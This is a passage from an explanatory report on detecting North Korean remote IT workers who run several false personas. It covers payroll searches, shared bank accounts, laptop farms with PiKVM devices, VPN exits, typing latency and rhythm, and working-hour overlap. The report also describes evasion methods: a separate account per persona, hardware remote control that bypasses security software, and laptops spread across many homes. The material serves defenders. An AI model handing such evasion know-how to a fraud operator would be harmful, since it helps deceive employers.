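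Equifax tried the method on its own staff in 2022. Tech.co's *Equifax Fires 24 Employees for Working a Second Job* reports that the database then covered about 105 million US workers, sometimes including their weekly pay. Equifax searched the records of more than 1,000 employees and contractors for overlapping pay periods, found 25 people with a second job and dismissed 24. Equifax confirmed to Entrepreneur an investigation into people suspected of "dual, full-time employment" but said only that it had dismissed "several".

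If the group was only slightly larger than 1,000, the 25 people made up about 2.5 percent of it. Based on national survey figures, about 0.26 percent of employed Americans (420,000 of roughly 160 million) hold two full-time jobs, about a tenth of that share. The rates may differ because Equifax searched a group it already suspected, because some of the second jobs were part-time, or because people are reluctant to report second jobs in surveys. An employer that assumes the national rate may underestimate how many honest second jobs its search will find.

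Equifax sells employers a product, *Talent Report Work Inform*, that provides automated, scheduled reports on whether their staff also work full-time elsewhere. The company's 2023 brochure presents it for use after the background check and onboarding. Repeated checks are also useful for detecting personas, because an operator may add jobs to an identity after the first employer has finished vetting it.

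The search would have suited the Knoot and Chapman cases, where identities had several employers each, but would have done little against the Wangs, whose identities averaged barely more than one employer each. Finding those identities would require the same search on bank account numbers. Payroll processors hold these numbers because they send the deposits, so the obstacle is more legal and contractual than technical.

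Incomplete coverage also limits the search. If a database held records from two-thirds of employers, chosen at random, it would cover both employers in only 44 percent of pairs (two-thirds times two-thirds). Contractors who invoice through a firm may not appear under their own names. The CFPB notes that workers can request a free report from The Work Number or freeze their data. Instead of waiting for a tax notice, a victim could check the report for jobs they never held.

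### Where the pay goes next

Workers tend to move their pay quickly. The MSMT describes them receiving it through banks or services such as PayPal, Payoneer and Wise, then sending it to apparently unrelated people in other countries, often China. Some convert it into stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar, which a broker eventually exchanges for cash or another currency. The MSMT expects cryptocurrency to become more common because payment platforms keep closing workers' accounts. The FBI warns employers to be wary of requests for pay in virtual currency.

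Sanctions that the U.S. Treasury announced on 28 October 2026 cover several of these later steps and name two Russians, eight North Koreans and one organisation. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) gives the amounts. Vitold Obertas, a Russian intermediary, allegedly converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency and at least $1.25 million in other currency from January 2025. The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (2026) identifies his client as Amnokgang. The other Russian, Ilya Boykov, allegedly exchanged about $3.5 million from 2024 for Alis, a company linked to a different North Korean IT organisation. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, attributes at least $3.5 million in cryptocurrency to Obertas, more than Newsroom America's two amounts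 for him combined.

Two of the North Koreans led teams of workers. Kim Ki Hyok allegedly transferred nearly $500,000 for his team and, according to Greig, was responsible, among other duties, for making sure its members met their earnings targets. Kim Hyo Dong allegedly helped move more than $100,000. Six other workers in Russia earned over $750,000 for the sanctioned organisation, the First Financial and Technical Development Center. The Treasury can impose sanctions without a trial, so no court has tested these figures.

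American companies may not deal with anyone on the sanctions list, but screening a payroll against it would probably find nothing, because the payroll names a persona or a facilitator. The sanctions are more useful to the banks and exchanges that handle the money later. Even there, a shared broker is only weak evidence that personas have the same operator, as was true of the banker in Shenyang. Amnokgang has used Obertas, a broker in Vietnam and an account helper in Argentina. The MSMT says Amnokgang's own IT workers generated only about 15 percent of the more than $2 million that passed through the Vietnamese broker. Treating the whole amount as wages would overstate the workers' income more than sixfold.

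Most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, so a company that pays two contractors in cryptocurrency can check whether both payments soon reach the same address. But exchanges pool their customers' money, so payments to two unrelated people who use the same exchange may also reach the same address.

### One cell's accounts

In late 2025 GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, found a private project containing the financial records of a North Korean cell. GitLab believes that the cell's manager controlled the project and that he and seven colleagues worked together in Beijing. More than 120 spreadsheets, presentations and documents tracked each member's earnings against a target. Between the first quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025 the cell earned about $1.64 million, or 87 percent of its $1.88 million target. GitLab gives an average of about $117,000 a quarter,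 but $1.64 million over those 15 quarters averages about $109,000.

GitLab also puts the cell's earnings at about $14,000 per member each quarter, excluding the manager, or roughly $4,700 a month. The six workers on the October sanctions list earned about $5,700 a month each if the Treasury's count starts in January 2025. Both figures are well below the $10,000 monthly quota that the MSMT reports. At the cell's rate, 3,200 workers would bring in about $180 million a year, roughly half of the MSMT's lowest estimate for 2024. The cell may not be typical, because it did freelance work and salaried jobs probably pay better. Its earnings were lowest in the final quarter on record, at above $11,000 per member. GitLab suggests that greater public awareness may explain the decline.

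Clients paid through digital payment processors, and members then withdrew the money to Chinese banks. The manager kept records for at least three of these banks, along with images of the Chinese identity cards that people need to open accounts. Each member's file also listed two to four outside contacts. GitLab thinks most of them were facilitators and some may have been victims or unwitting helpers. If no two members shared a contact, the seven members had between 14 and 28 names to work under. The manager's spreadsheets linked all the names and payment accounts, but a client would have seen only one of each.

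Investigators can sometimes rebuild part of such a ledger from payment accounts. The MSMT used several accounts to estimate that a North Korean team in Laos probably earned more than $1.2 million between March 2023 and June 2024. This was possible because investigators already knew which accounts the team controlled.

### When every persona has its own account

Matching account numbers fails if each persona uses a different facilitator's account. The MSMT describes a woman in Argentina who created and maintained more than 20 Payoneer accounts for two North Korean workers. She recruited and paid people, mostly Argentines, to lend their identities, and helped the workers through security questions and identity checks. An employer comparing account numbers would have found no matches, and even Payoneer would have seen more than 20 account holders with real identities. The two workers belonged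 to different companies, Amnokgang and Ryugyong, so sharing a helper did not mean they were on the same team. Payoneer has since closed the accounts.

A single worker can spread payments similarly. GitLab describes one in Moscow who rotated through accounts on at least three payment processors and wrote invoices payable to people in China, Poland and Spain. Each processor would have seen only part of his income. According to the 2022 guidance, some workers also keep a separate device for each bank account, which makes it harder for a bank to link the accounts by device.

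The likelihood ratio can measure the strength of the evidence when a search finds no shared account. With the earlier invented rates (40 in 100 linked pairs share an account, and 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs do), finding no shared account has a ratio of about 0.6 (0.6 divided by 0.9999), which is only weak evidence that the two personas are separate. If operators moved to separate accounts until only 5 in 100 linked pairs shared one, a match would still be strong evidence, with a ratio of 500, but finding no match would have a ratio of about 0.95 and be almost no evidence that the personas are separate.

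## Shared laptops, homes and networks

Personas with separate bank accounts may still have their company laptops in the same house, because an operator abroad needs somewhere to keep each laptop online. The employer manages the laptop, so it can collect far more information about the laptop than about the worker's bank account.

Some of this information comes from the house where the laptop is kept, and some from the operator's end of the connection. As in the court cases, a shared house may mean only that the personas share a facilitator. Signs that one person abroad controls two laptops are rarer but provide better evidence of a common operator.

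### Inside a laptop farm

Microsoft's report *Jasper Sleet*, named after the company's label for North Korean IT workers, describes how a facilitator who receives a laptop either signs in and installs software that lets the worker connect from abroad, or forwards the laptop overseas. Fortune reports that facilitators turn the laptops on each morning, and that laptop farms are now appearing outside the United States.

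Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* describes a laptop farm inside one house. It appears to concern the suspicious applicant whom the firm knowingly hired and sent a laptop. He claimed on his résumé to live in Florida, but the delivery address he gave had no connection to the real Florida resident whose identity he was using. Through the laptop's camera, Nisos saw what looked like a closet containing several devices. The home network had about 40 devices, 20 of which were part of the farm. Workers abroad controlled the laptops through PiKVMs, a common make of KVM-over-IP device, and each laptop was for a job at a different company.

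None of those employers could have found a second worker at that address in its own files. But the laptops shared a home network, so one employer might have detected the others with security software that can list nearby devices. In the blog post *Be KVM, Do Fraud*, the pseudonymous security researcher Wav3 searches such lists for control devices, using the part of each device's network address that identifies its maker. The method produces false alarms, for example when an employee works in a shared office with many Raspberry Pis, the small computers on which many KVM-over-IP devices run. Wav3 also warns that some makers of control devices make travel routers. The lists would also include a family's phones and televisions, so an employer that collects the lists learns about people it does not employ.

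The FBI (2025) advises companies to ship equipment only to the address on the worker's identity documents, and to ask for more proof if the worker wants it sent elsewhere. This check would have stopped the Nisos applicant, at least until he produced better documents. It would not stop a facilitator who lends both a name and a home, because the documents, the address and the laptop's location would all match.

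Once the laptop is running, the employer can see which internet connection it uses and whether it moves. Staying in one place is weak evidence, since many honest people leave their laptop on a desk at home. It is more unusual for a laptop to move again just after delivery.

### Remote control by software or by hardware

Remote desktop programs are the simpler method. The Justice Department says Prince installed them on employers' laptops in New York without permission. The FBI names AnyDesk, TeamViewer, RustDesk, Chrome Remote Desktop and Splashtop among the programs that North Korean workers still use. An employer can find them in a list of installed software. Many IT departments use the same programs to help staff, so this check works best when the company has approved one program and the worker installs another.

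Some remote-access programs log an identifier for the computer that connects. If the same outside computer had connected to two workers' laptops, that would be evidence that one operator controlled both, once the employer had ruled out its own support staff.

A KVM-over-IP device plugs into the laptop's video and USB ports. The laptop treats it as an ordinary monitor, keyboard and mouse, and the operator can take control before the operating system starts. TinyPilot, which makes one, says its product installs no software or drivers, so a search for remote desktop programs would not find it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Remote Access Tools* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, warns that such hardware can bypass security software, and Microsoft's incident responders have seen PiKVM devices do so.

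The remaining evidence is in the laptop's hardware records. A USB device usually reports its maker, model and serial number to the computer, and a monitor sends similar details. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting IP KVMs*, tested two control devices on Linux computers. The NanoKVM reported its name over USB. The PiKVM was harder to recognise over USB, but its name appeared as the monitor's model. Many security products check for unusual USB devices, but Ullrich knew of none that checked monitor details. Owners can change these names, so finding no match does not rule out a control device.

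People working under their real identities use these devices too. Grumpy Goose Labs' *Unemployfuscation*, a post on an incident response blog, mentions that they are popular with technology enthusiasts and people who work while travelling. Ullrich adds that an employee could attach one to an office computer to work from home unnoticed. An employer may still dismiss these people for breaking its rules, but a control device alone does not show that a worker is using a false identity.

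### The first days of one laptop

Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* follows a single laptop from its setup to its apparent arrival in a laptop farm. In August 2026 another security vendor warned a financial services company that one of its new workers might be North Korean. Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, then installed its software on the worker's laptop. Windows had kept records of earlier connections, so the investigators could reconstruct the days before the installation. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

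| Date and time | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| 24 July | The company's IT provider sets up the laptop on the provider's own guest Wi-Fi |
| 27 July | The worker's account receives its first emails and signs in to several cloud services |
| 31 July, 04:16 | The laptop connects to a portable travel router |
| 31 July, 16:51 | It joins a home Wi-Fi network called "Pickle_Rick" |
| 31 July, 20:14 | The user resets the account password |
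| 31 July, 21:10 | Someone plugs in a USB serial adapter, which technicians use to configure equipment |
| 31 July, 21:12 | Someone connects a PiKVM V4 Mini |
| 31 July, 21:26 | The laptop switches to a wired connection and never uses Wi-Fi again |
| 31 July, 21:58 | Windows registers the PiKVM's audio device |
| 4 August, 22:36 | Windows registers a Guermok USB video capture card as a webcam |

The laptop had probably reached its delivery address by 27 July. Huntress found it odd that the laptop then spent many hours connected to a travel router, and suggests someone may have been carrying it to a new location. Just over four hours after the laptop joined the home network, it was connected to a device for controlling it over the internet. Fourteen minutes later it switched to a wired connection, which Huntress reads as a possible sign that it had been set up permanently in a laptop farm.

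The browser history fits this explanation. On the evening of 31 July the user visited websites for testing sound and microphones. On 3 August, minutes before a Zoom meeting, the user looked up the laptop's public internet address. The company added that the worker had refused to show the room and was reluctant to appear on camera.

These records are strong grounds for doubting where the worker was, and therefore who they were. But they cover only one laptop, so they cannot be used to tell whether the house held other laptops or the operator had other personas. If a second employer's laptop had joined the same home network, comparing the two sets of records could have linked the laptops.

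### How two devices exposed a worker elsewhere

A PiKVM lets the operator control the laptop and see its screen, but the laptop's own camera still shows the room around it, which in the Nisos case was a closet. The capture card lets the operator send other video to the laptop. Programs such as Zoom treat that video as a webcam picture, so the operator can appear in a meeting through a laptop in another country.

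Huntress does not regard a Guermok card on its own as evidence of North Korean involvement, because people who stream games or record video use similar cards. The combination with a PiKVM, which the investigators had also seen in other incidents, caught their attention. They searched for both devices on the computers they monitor and found a suspicious laptop at a different company, where the worker had started 13 days earlier, apparently in a sales and marketing job.

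Further checks supported the suspicion. The worker had used VDO.Ninja, a free program for sending audio and video over the internet, apparently to share the laptop's screen. Someone had posted links to the weekly Zoom meetings, with their passwords, on a public website for sharing code. A person working alone would have little reason to do that, so several people may have been working as this persona. The identity documents appeared to combine a real person's details with an altered photograph.

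Searching for both devices can return a higher proportion of operators than searching for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators use both devices to control ten of the 100,000 laptops a security company monitors. Another 200 laptops belong to honest people who own a control device, and two of those people also own a capture card. A search for control devices would return 210 laptops, about 5 percent of them controlled by operators. A search for both devices would return 12, about 83 percent of them controlled by operators. Huntress does not give the number of innocent users that its search returned, so the real success rate is unknown.

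Two laptops with the same equipment may have different operators, because anyone can buy both products and separate teams may follow the same advice about what to use. Huntress does not attribute the two workers to one operator. Its investigators learned what to look for from the first case, then used a search to determine whether the second worker was who they claimed to be.

### What can link two laptops

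A shared delivery address is the easiest link to check. Network records help when workers give different addresses but their laptops end up in the same house. Laptops on one home network normally share a public internet address, but that address can change, and some internet providers put many customers behind a single one. The Wi-Fi name is a weaker clue, particularly when it is a joke from a popular cartoon, such as "Pickle_Rick". The router's hardware address is a better clue because it should be unique to that router, and computers often store it. Two laptops that have stored the same router address have almost certainly been on the same network, though it could be a hotel's or a shared office's.

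Microsoft can compare sign-ins across many customers, and it treats a sign-in from the internet address of a known North Korean laptop farm as a warning sign. After investigators confirm one farm, this check could reveal other employers' laptops in the same house. Internet providers sometimes reassign addresses, so an old address could point to an innocent household.

A matching serial number or USB fingerprint may identify a type of device, but it does not show that one device was attached to two laptops. Many KVM-over-IP devices have the same default serial number as every other unit of their model, and some share it with another brand. Wav3's list of default settings shows the same number for PiKVM and a GL.iNet device, and for TinyPilot and a BliKVM device. Grumpy Goose Labs warns that the fingerprint CrowdStrike's software calculates from a USB device's details is also the same for different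 units with the same settings.

Other USB equipment, including many memory sticks, does carry an individual serial number. If a facilitator used the same stick to set up several laptops, each laptop could hold a record of the stick. The match would identify the facilitator's equipment rather than the operator.

A shared sign-in device may be more revealing. Many companies require a second step after the password, such as approving a request on a phone. Agarwal and Jamodkar (2025), in *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet's Insider Access Campaign*, found that one device had repeatedly completed this step for several accounts at the same company. The sign-ins also had identical session identifiers and came from the same internet provider and location. They took this as a strong sign that false personas were being run from shared computers, shared virtual desktops or compromised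 devices.

One phone used to approve sign-ins for several workers has fewer innocent explanations than a shared home. Two colleagues who live together share an address and a router, but they would not normally approve each other's sign-ins. A facilitator could still hold the phone for personas with different operators, so investigators would want to know who was approving the requests.

### What a shared VPN address proves

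A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a customer's internet traffic through the provider's servers. Websites receive the server's address, known as the exit address, instead of the customer's. A proxy service works similarly, and some proxies use addresses that belong to ordinary homes.

When an operator works through a laptop farm, the employer usually sees the internet address of the home where the laptop is kept, because the traffic leaves from the laptop. A VPN address is more likely to appear when the operator opens company email or files on another computer. Nisos found a VPN address during recruitment by using canary tokens, which are files or links that report the internet address of whoever opens them. The applicant was connecting through Astrill, a VPN popular in China that many North Korean workers use.

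In February 2026 an Australian customer asked Huntress to investigate three employees it suspected of being North Koreans posing as Chinese healthcare workers. Huntress analysed six months of account records and found that all three accounts had used Astrill VPN, the commercial proxy service IPRoyal, and WorkTitans, a "bulletproof" hosting company, meaning one that tolerates customers other hosts would remove. Few honest employees would use all three, so the combination was a good reason to investigate each worker further. It was also some evidence that the workers were connected, but North Korean teams with different operators might choose the same services. Two of the workers were linked more directly, because their identity papers appeared to come from the same forger.

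How strongly a shared VPN exit address suggests a common operator depends on which workers the employer compares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all of an operator's personas use one VPN service, and 20 in 100 pairs of them share an exit address during a month. If only 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs of employees do, the likelihood ratio is 2,000. But if the employer already knows that both workers use this VPN, the relevant comparison is with unrelated pairs of its customers. Because the service has a limited number of exits, 10 in 100 of those pairs might share one, and the ratio falls to 2. Most of the apparent strength came from how unusual it is for employees to use this VPN, which is a reason to check each user but not to assume that they work together.

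VPNs also cause false alarms about individual workers. Microsoft looks for "impossible travel", such as an account that signs in from the United States and then from China sooner than anyone could make the journey. An American who turns on a VPN with a foreign exit server can appear to make the same kind of trip. Microsoft's automated system therefore treats impossible travel as one of several weak signals, and human analysts confirm a case before the company warns the customer.

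### Twenty laptops in one house or twenty houses

Early totals from Texas already fitted the FBI's report of more farms with fewer laptops in each, but the Texas farms may be even smaller than those totals suggested. The Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) reports that the 187 seized devices included both laptops and KVM devices. If every laptop had its own KVM device, agents found about 93 laptops in more than 40 homes, or just over two per home. The June 2025 average of six to seven per site counted only laptops, so the number of laptops per farm may have fallen more steeply than it first appeared.

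The table shows the effect on address matching for a hypothetical operator with 20 laptops, one for each persona. It gives the number of laptop pairs, out of 190 possible, that share an address under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Pairs that share an address | Laptops found in a search of one home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 home with 20 laptops | 190 | 20 |
| 4 homes with 5 laptops each | 40 | 5 |
| 10 homes with 2 laptops each | 10 | 2 |
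| 20 homes with 1 laptop each | 0 | 1 |

With the laptops spread across four homes, address matches would reveal 21 percent of the links between personas. With ten homes they would reveal 5 percent, and with a separate home for each laptop, none. In that last case, as with bank accounts, the lack of a match would not be evidence of different operators.

An individual employer may notice little difference, because if the 20 laptops belong to 20 companies, each sees one worker at one address in all four arrangements. The change mainly affects those who can compare several companies, such as security firms, police and the IT providers that ship laptops for many clients. The change also weakens checks on neighbouring devices, because a lone laptop has no other farm machines near it.

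Old address records can recover some of the lost links. Suppose each of the 20 homes hosts three laptops over two years, one at a time. The operator then uses 60 laptops, and each home provides three pairs that share an address, or 60 pairs in all. Only someone who kept the earlier addresses would find these matches. The FBI reports that these workers change street addresses unusually often, which would reduce the number of matches.

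Many small farms are also harder to run than a few large ones. An operator with 20 homes has to find up to 20 willing hosts, send them instructions and pay them, and any of them might talk to the police. Each payment can leave a record, as the transfer notes in the Wang case did. The FBI says that operators recruit hosts through fake advertisements on job boards and have threatened Americans with violence to make them continue. The threats suggest that hosts are not easy to replace.

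## Typing delay, typing rhythm and working hours

Laptops spread across many homes can still have the same typist. Keystroke delay may reveal that the typist is far away, and typing rhythm and working hours may link one laptop to another.

### The Amazon case

In December 2025 Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Bloomberg about a systems administrator whose keystrokes took too long to arrive. heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* reports that a staffing agency had filled the post with someone it believed to be in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. The typing delay should have been a few dozen milliseconds (thousandths of a second), but *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* (Underhill, 2025) reports that it consistently exceeded 110 milliseconds.

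Amazon found that someone was controlling the laptop remotely and traced the connection as far as China. The machine had no access to sensitive systems, so the security team could watch for a few days before removing the worker. The job application matched a pattern Amazon had seen in other North Korean applicants, who tend to list the same foreign schools and employers and misuse "a" and "the".

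Reports of the interview differ on how much the delay contributed to the detection. Heise reports that the delay set off the alarm. PC Gamer's *Keystroke lag alerts Amazon security staff* reports that monitoring software first flagged unusual behaviour on the laptop, which drew attention to the delay, and that the résumé then confirmed the suspicion. Schmidt said that if Amazon had not been looking for North Korean workers, it "would not have found them". A company that set an alarm at 100 milliseconds without already suspecting such workers would probably catch mostly travellers and people with poor connections.

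heise also places the laptop in Chapman's house. This is probably a mistake, because Underhill dates the discovery to 2025, long after agents had searched her home.

Typing delay can explain only a small part of Amazon's results, because applicants do not yet have a company laptop. Between April 2024 and December 2025, Amazon blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean attempts to get hired. *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the count roughly doubled over the following year. Another Amazon security executive, CJ Moses, told DiMolfetta that applicants now use AI to make false work histories harder to spot. A résumé like the one that gave the administrator away might therefore be less revealing today.

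### How far away is 110 milliseconds?

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a minimum delay that no equipment can reduce. Arizona is about 1,800 kilometres from Seattle, where Amazon has its head office, so a signal between them needs at least 9 milliseconds each way, or 18 for the round trip. Northeastern China is roughly 10,000 kilometres from Arizona, so a signal needs at least 50 milliseconds each way, or 100 for the round trip.

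A delay therefore sets a maximum distance to the typist but no minimum. A round trip of 30 milliseconds rules out China. A round trip of 110 milliseconds is possible from anywhere within 11,000 kilometres, including a nearby house with bad Wi-Fi. An honest worker in rural Arizona who connects through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up would have a delay of about 480 milliseconds, more than four times the suspect's.

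Public accounts do not specify what Amazon measured. The measurement must have captured something about the connection between the operator and the laptop, because the delay PC Gamer describes, between typing on the laptop and the input reaching Seattle, is the same whoever is typing. A key pressed in China reaches the Arizona laptop at least 50 milliseconds later, but the laptop then passes it to Seattle as quickly as if someone in the room had pressed it.

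Security software on the laptop records when a key press arrives, but not when an operator on another continent pressed the key. It may still be able to estimate the delay, depending on how the operator controls the laptop.

- **Remote desktop program:** The program exchanges data with another computer, so security software can time how long that computer takes to reply. If the connection passes through a relay server, the reply may come from the relay, which could be much closer than the operator.
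- **KVM-over-IP device:** The device has its own internet connection, so security software on the laptop has no connection to time.
- **Either method:** Software can measure how quickly the user responds to something on the screen. The picture has to travel to the operator and the key press has to travel back, so the response includes a full round trip. It also includes the person's reaction time, which varies by more than 100 milliseconds, so only an average over many responses would be useful. Even then, a distant typist could look like a slow one.

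The 110-millisecond figure is surprisingly low for a round trip to China, because cables rarely follow the shortest path and remote-control programs need time to compress and send the picture. Amazon may have measured the delay in one direction or the delay to a relay, but this is unclear from the reports.

Typing delay mainly helps to establish whether a worker is where they claim to be. It is poor at linking personas because any two operators in the same region will have similar delays. Changes in the delay might be more useful. If the delay on two laptops in different states jumped at 14:07 and recovered at 14:52, the two probably shared a connection somewhere, perhaps the operator's own, although an internet fault affecting a whole city would cause the same pattern. Both this idea and the example are hypothetical.

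### Recognising a person by their typing

*Keystroke dynamics* means recognising people by the rhythm of their typing. A program records when each key goes down and comes up, and calculates how long the person holds each key and how much time passes between one key and the next. In one sample in a public data set, a typist held the full stop for 149 milliseconds and pressed "t" 249 milliseconds after releasing it.

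A simple way to compare two typing samples is to take the difference between each timing and the person's usual value, divide it by how much that person normally varies, and add up the results. As an invented example, if someone usually holds "e" for 100 milliseconds, give or take 10, a hold of 130 adds 3 to the total. The same hold would add only 1 if the person normally varied by 30. A low total suggests the same typist. The program's user chooses the threshold below which two samples count as a match.

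A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers but misses more true matches. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common, so lower is better.

The data set above comes from a 2009 benchmark, Killourhy and Maxion's *Keystroke Dynamics*, in which 51 people each typed the same ten-character password 400 times, in eight sessions at least a day apart. The researchers trained 14 detection methods on each person's first 200 attempts, then tested them on that person's remaining 200 and on attempts by the other 50 people. The simple method just described had the lowest average equal error rate, 9.62 percent.

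Recent methods use neural networks and can compare typing samples of different text, which matters because two personas rarely type the same sentences. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a competition that tested programs on 15,000 desktop typists who were not in the training data. Each person typed 15 sentences of about 50 characters. The programs used five of these as a reference and compared them with the other ten and with sentences by 20 other people, for a total of 2.25 million comparisons.

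The winning program had an equal error rate of 3.33 percent with one threshold for everyone. With a separate threshold for each person, the rate fell to 0.77 percent. But the researchers used the test scores to pick the best threshold for each person, so an employer should expect a higher rate.

The published error rates also give likelihood ratios directly, both for a match and for a failure to match.

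| Unrelated pairs that match | True pairs that match | Ratio for a match | Ratio for no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.49% | 10 | 0.006 |
| 3.33% | 96.67% | 29 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 88.04% | 88 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 55.83% | 558 | 0.44 |

Under test conditions, then, typing rhythm can be strong evidence for or against a shared operator, unlike bank accounts, where finding no match means little. It still works badly for searching a whole workforce. A hypothetical company with 1,000 remote workers, three of them personas typed by one person, has 499,500 pairs of workers, of which three are true matches. At the strictest threshold in the table, the program would flag one or two of the true pairs and about 500 false ones. If the company compared only three workers it already suspected, the chance of any false match would be about 0.3 percent.

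### From the laboratory to a remote laptop

The competition's conditions were easier than those at work. Each person typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device, copying text they had just read, whereas workers write their own text over months. Most participants were Americans and native English speakers, so the error rates may not apply to an international workforce. With a single threshold, the winning program made errors in 5.6 percent of comparisons for women aged 45 to 79 and 3.2 percent for men aged 18 to 26.

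Researchers are now working on some of these problems. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) covers eight weeks of typing and identifies a gap in earlier research on how newer neural networks perform on fixed text as the time between samples grows. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (2026) deals with recognising a person who changes devices. Device changes may matter less when one operator controls several employers' laptops from one keyboard.

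Remote control can distort typing rhythm if the connection delay varies. If every key event arrives exactly 110 milliseconds late, the intervals between events stay the same. But if a key press takes 110 milliseconds to arrive and the release takes 135, a hold of 149 milliseconds is recorded as 174. The software may also send finished text instead of separate presses and releases, as when the operator pastes in a paragraph, which leaves no rhythm to record.

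These distortions could cause both kinds of error. One person's typing may look different on two laptops if one connection is much less steady, and two strangers' typing may look more alike if they use the same type of control device and it passes on key presses at fixed intervals. The 2025 study *User Authentication on Remote Connections with Siamese Networks* tests recognition over remote connections, including how well the programs cope with noise, which by its account earlier work had not examined.

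Stragapede and colleagues list linking several accounts to one typist among the uses of typing-rhythm analysis. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) applies the idea to social media by comparing anonymous typing samples with samples from verified users. Its typing data came from volunteers, not from real accounts spreading false news. It is unclear whether any employer has publicly linked personas in this way. Amazon's published account describes the delay in one worker's typing, and prosecutors in the Chapman and Wang cases described houses, documents and bank accounts.

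A match would also identify only the typist. If a freelancer typed for two operators, a match would wrongly merge them, as a shared facilitator can.

### What working hours reveal

Employers usually have records of working hours already, because email, file storage and login systems store the time of each action. An analyst counts a worker's actions in each hour of the day over several weeks, then compares the counts with normal working hours in the claimed location.

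Huntress did this for the three suspected workers at its Australian customer, using six months of records. For each account, less than half of the activity fell within the expected business hours, and activity peaked at exactly midnight UTC. This is 9 a.m. in North Korea, but it is also 8 a.m. in China, where the workers claimed to come from, and 10 or 11 a.m. in Sydney, so the peak fits both the suspicion and the workers' own story. Some of the peak may also come from scheduled computer tasks, which often run at midnight UTC. The activity outside business hours is more informative, although Huntress treats unusual hours as stronger evidence when they occur together with VPN use or other suspicious behaviour.

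DTEX's advisory describes a similar combination of heavy access at odd hours and little collaboration with colleagues, often alongside programs that stop the screen from locking. These programs can make an account look active when nobody is using it, so typing and completed work are better measures of activity than time logged in.

Parents, night owls and people with second jobs work odd hours too. Operators can also adopt the employer's hours, although someone in Beijing keeping nine-to-five New York hours would work from nine or ten at night until five or six in the morning. Clock changes might help expose a false location. Most of the United States changes its clocks twice a year, while China and North Korea do not, so an American's whole routine usually shifts by an hour in UTC. The meetings of an operator in either country would shift too, but their other habits might not. This check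 would be of little use for workers who claim to live in Arizona, because most of the state does not change its clocks.

Similar working hours are weak evidence of a common operator, because thousands of unrelated people share a time zone. If two workers are never active in the same minute, that can be much stronger evidence.

### One person cannot type in two places at once

Suppose that two workers at the same company each type during 30 percent of a 480-minute working day. If they work independently, both should be typing at the same time for about 9 percent of the day (0.3 × 0.3), or 43 minutes. If one person is behind both accounts and switches between them, the overlap should be close to zero.

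One day without overlapping activity is weak evidence, because people work in stretches rather than in scattered minutes. If two unrelated workers are each active in five of a day's 16 half-hour blocks, chosen at random, they will have no block in common on about 11 percent of days. If each day were independent, this would happen on five days in a row about once in 75,000 times, and a few weeks without overlap would almost never happen by chance.

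But days are not independent, because people have routines. A customer support agent on the morning shift will never overlap with one on the evening shift, however many weeks the analyst examines. The same is true of colleagues in distant time zones.

An analyst can allow for routines by comparing one worker's Monday with the other worker's Tuesday, Wednesday and so on. These mismatched days keep each person's usual hours but remove any direct connection between the two workers' activity. The analyst can then compare the overlap on the same day with the average overlap on mismatched days, which is what their routines alone would produce. The table gives invented examples.

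| Pair | Overlap on mismatched days | Overlap on the same day | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated office workers | 43 minutes | 41 minutes | No sign of a link |
| A morning worker and an evening worker | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | The test cannot tell |
| One person switching between accounts | 43 minutes | 1 minute | Worth investigating |

The method would miss an operator who always works as one persona in the morning and another in the afternoon. It can also mislead when honest colleagues take turns, for example because they share a single-user software licence, cover each other's breaks or alternate on-call days. An employer can check most of these explanations with a manager before suspecting anyone.

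An analyst who works in whole minutes will count an overlap when one person types on one laptop for 20 seconds and on another for the next 30. Records of single keystrokes avoid this if the two laptops' clocks agree, but few employers collect them. Ordinary logs of emails and opened files contain far fewer events. If each worker produced 20 logged actions a day at random times, only about 0.8 pairs of actions a day would fall in the same minute, on average, so the analyst would need several weeks of data before an absence of overlaps meant much.

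Checking whether two suspected personas avoid being active at the same time requires one set of records that covers both. Company C in the Wang case employed three personas at once, and Huntress had six months of activity for three accounts at one customer. Two independent workers who overlapped for 43 minutes a day would overlap for about 5,600 minutes over 130 working days, so avoidance would be easy to detect. Huntress does not report making this comparison, and prosecutors do not mention one at Company C. It is unclear whether anyone has published a case that relied on this test. When the personas work for different companies, only a security firm or software provider that serves both could compare their activity.

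Two workers whose typing often overlaps may still share an operator, because an operator can be a team. A cell with seven members can type in seven sessions at once, and AI agents can do the same for a single person.

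## Reused documents, faces, accounts and style

A team that types in seven sessions at once may still build all its personas from the same material. Each persona needs identity papers, photographs, a résumé, an email address and usually some public code, and reusing good items saves the operator work. Employers receive most of this material before the worker's first day, and some of it stays on public websites for years.

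A forged passport can prove that a persona is false, but linking that persona to another depends on finding the same unusual item in the material from both.

### A production line and a worker with 21 names

In February 2026 GitLab, which also found the Beijing cell's pay ledger, described two collections of personas that North Koreans had stored on its site.

One group with ten accounts, probably a small team of programmers, had automated the creation of identities. The team collected photographs from social media and AI image generators, swapped faces to produce new portraits and put these on fake passports. It then opened email and professional networking accounts in the invented names. Team members ran the accounts through one server, mostly to approach possible clients.

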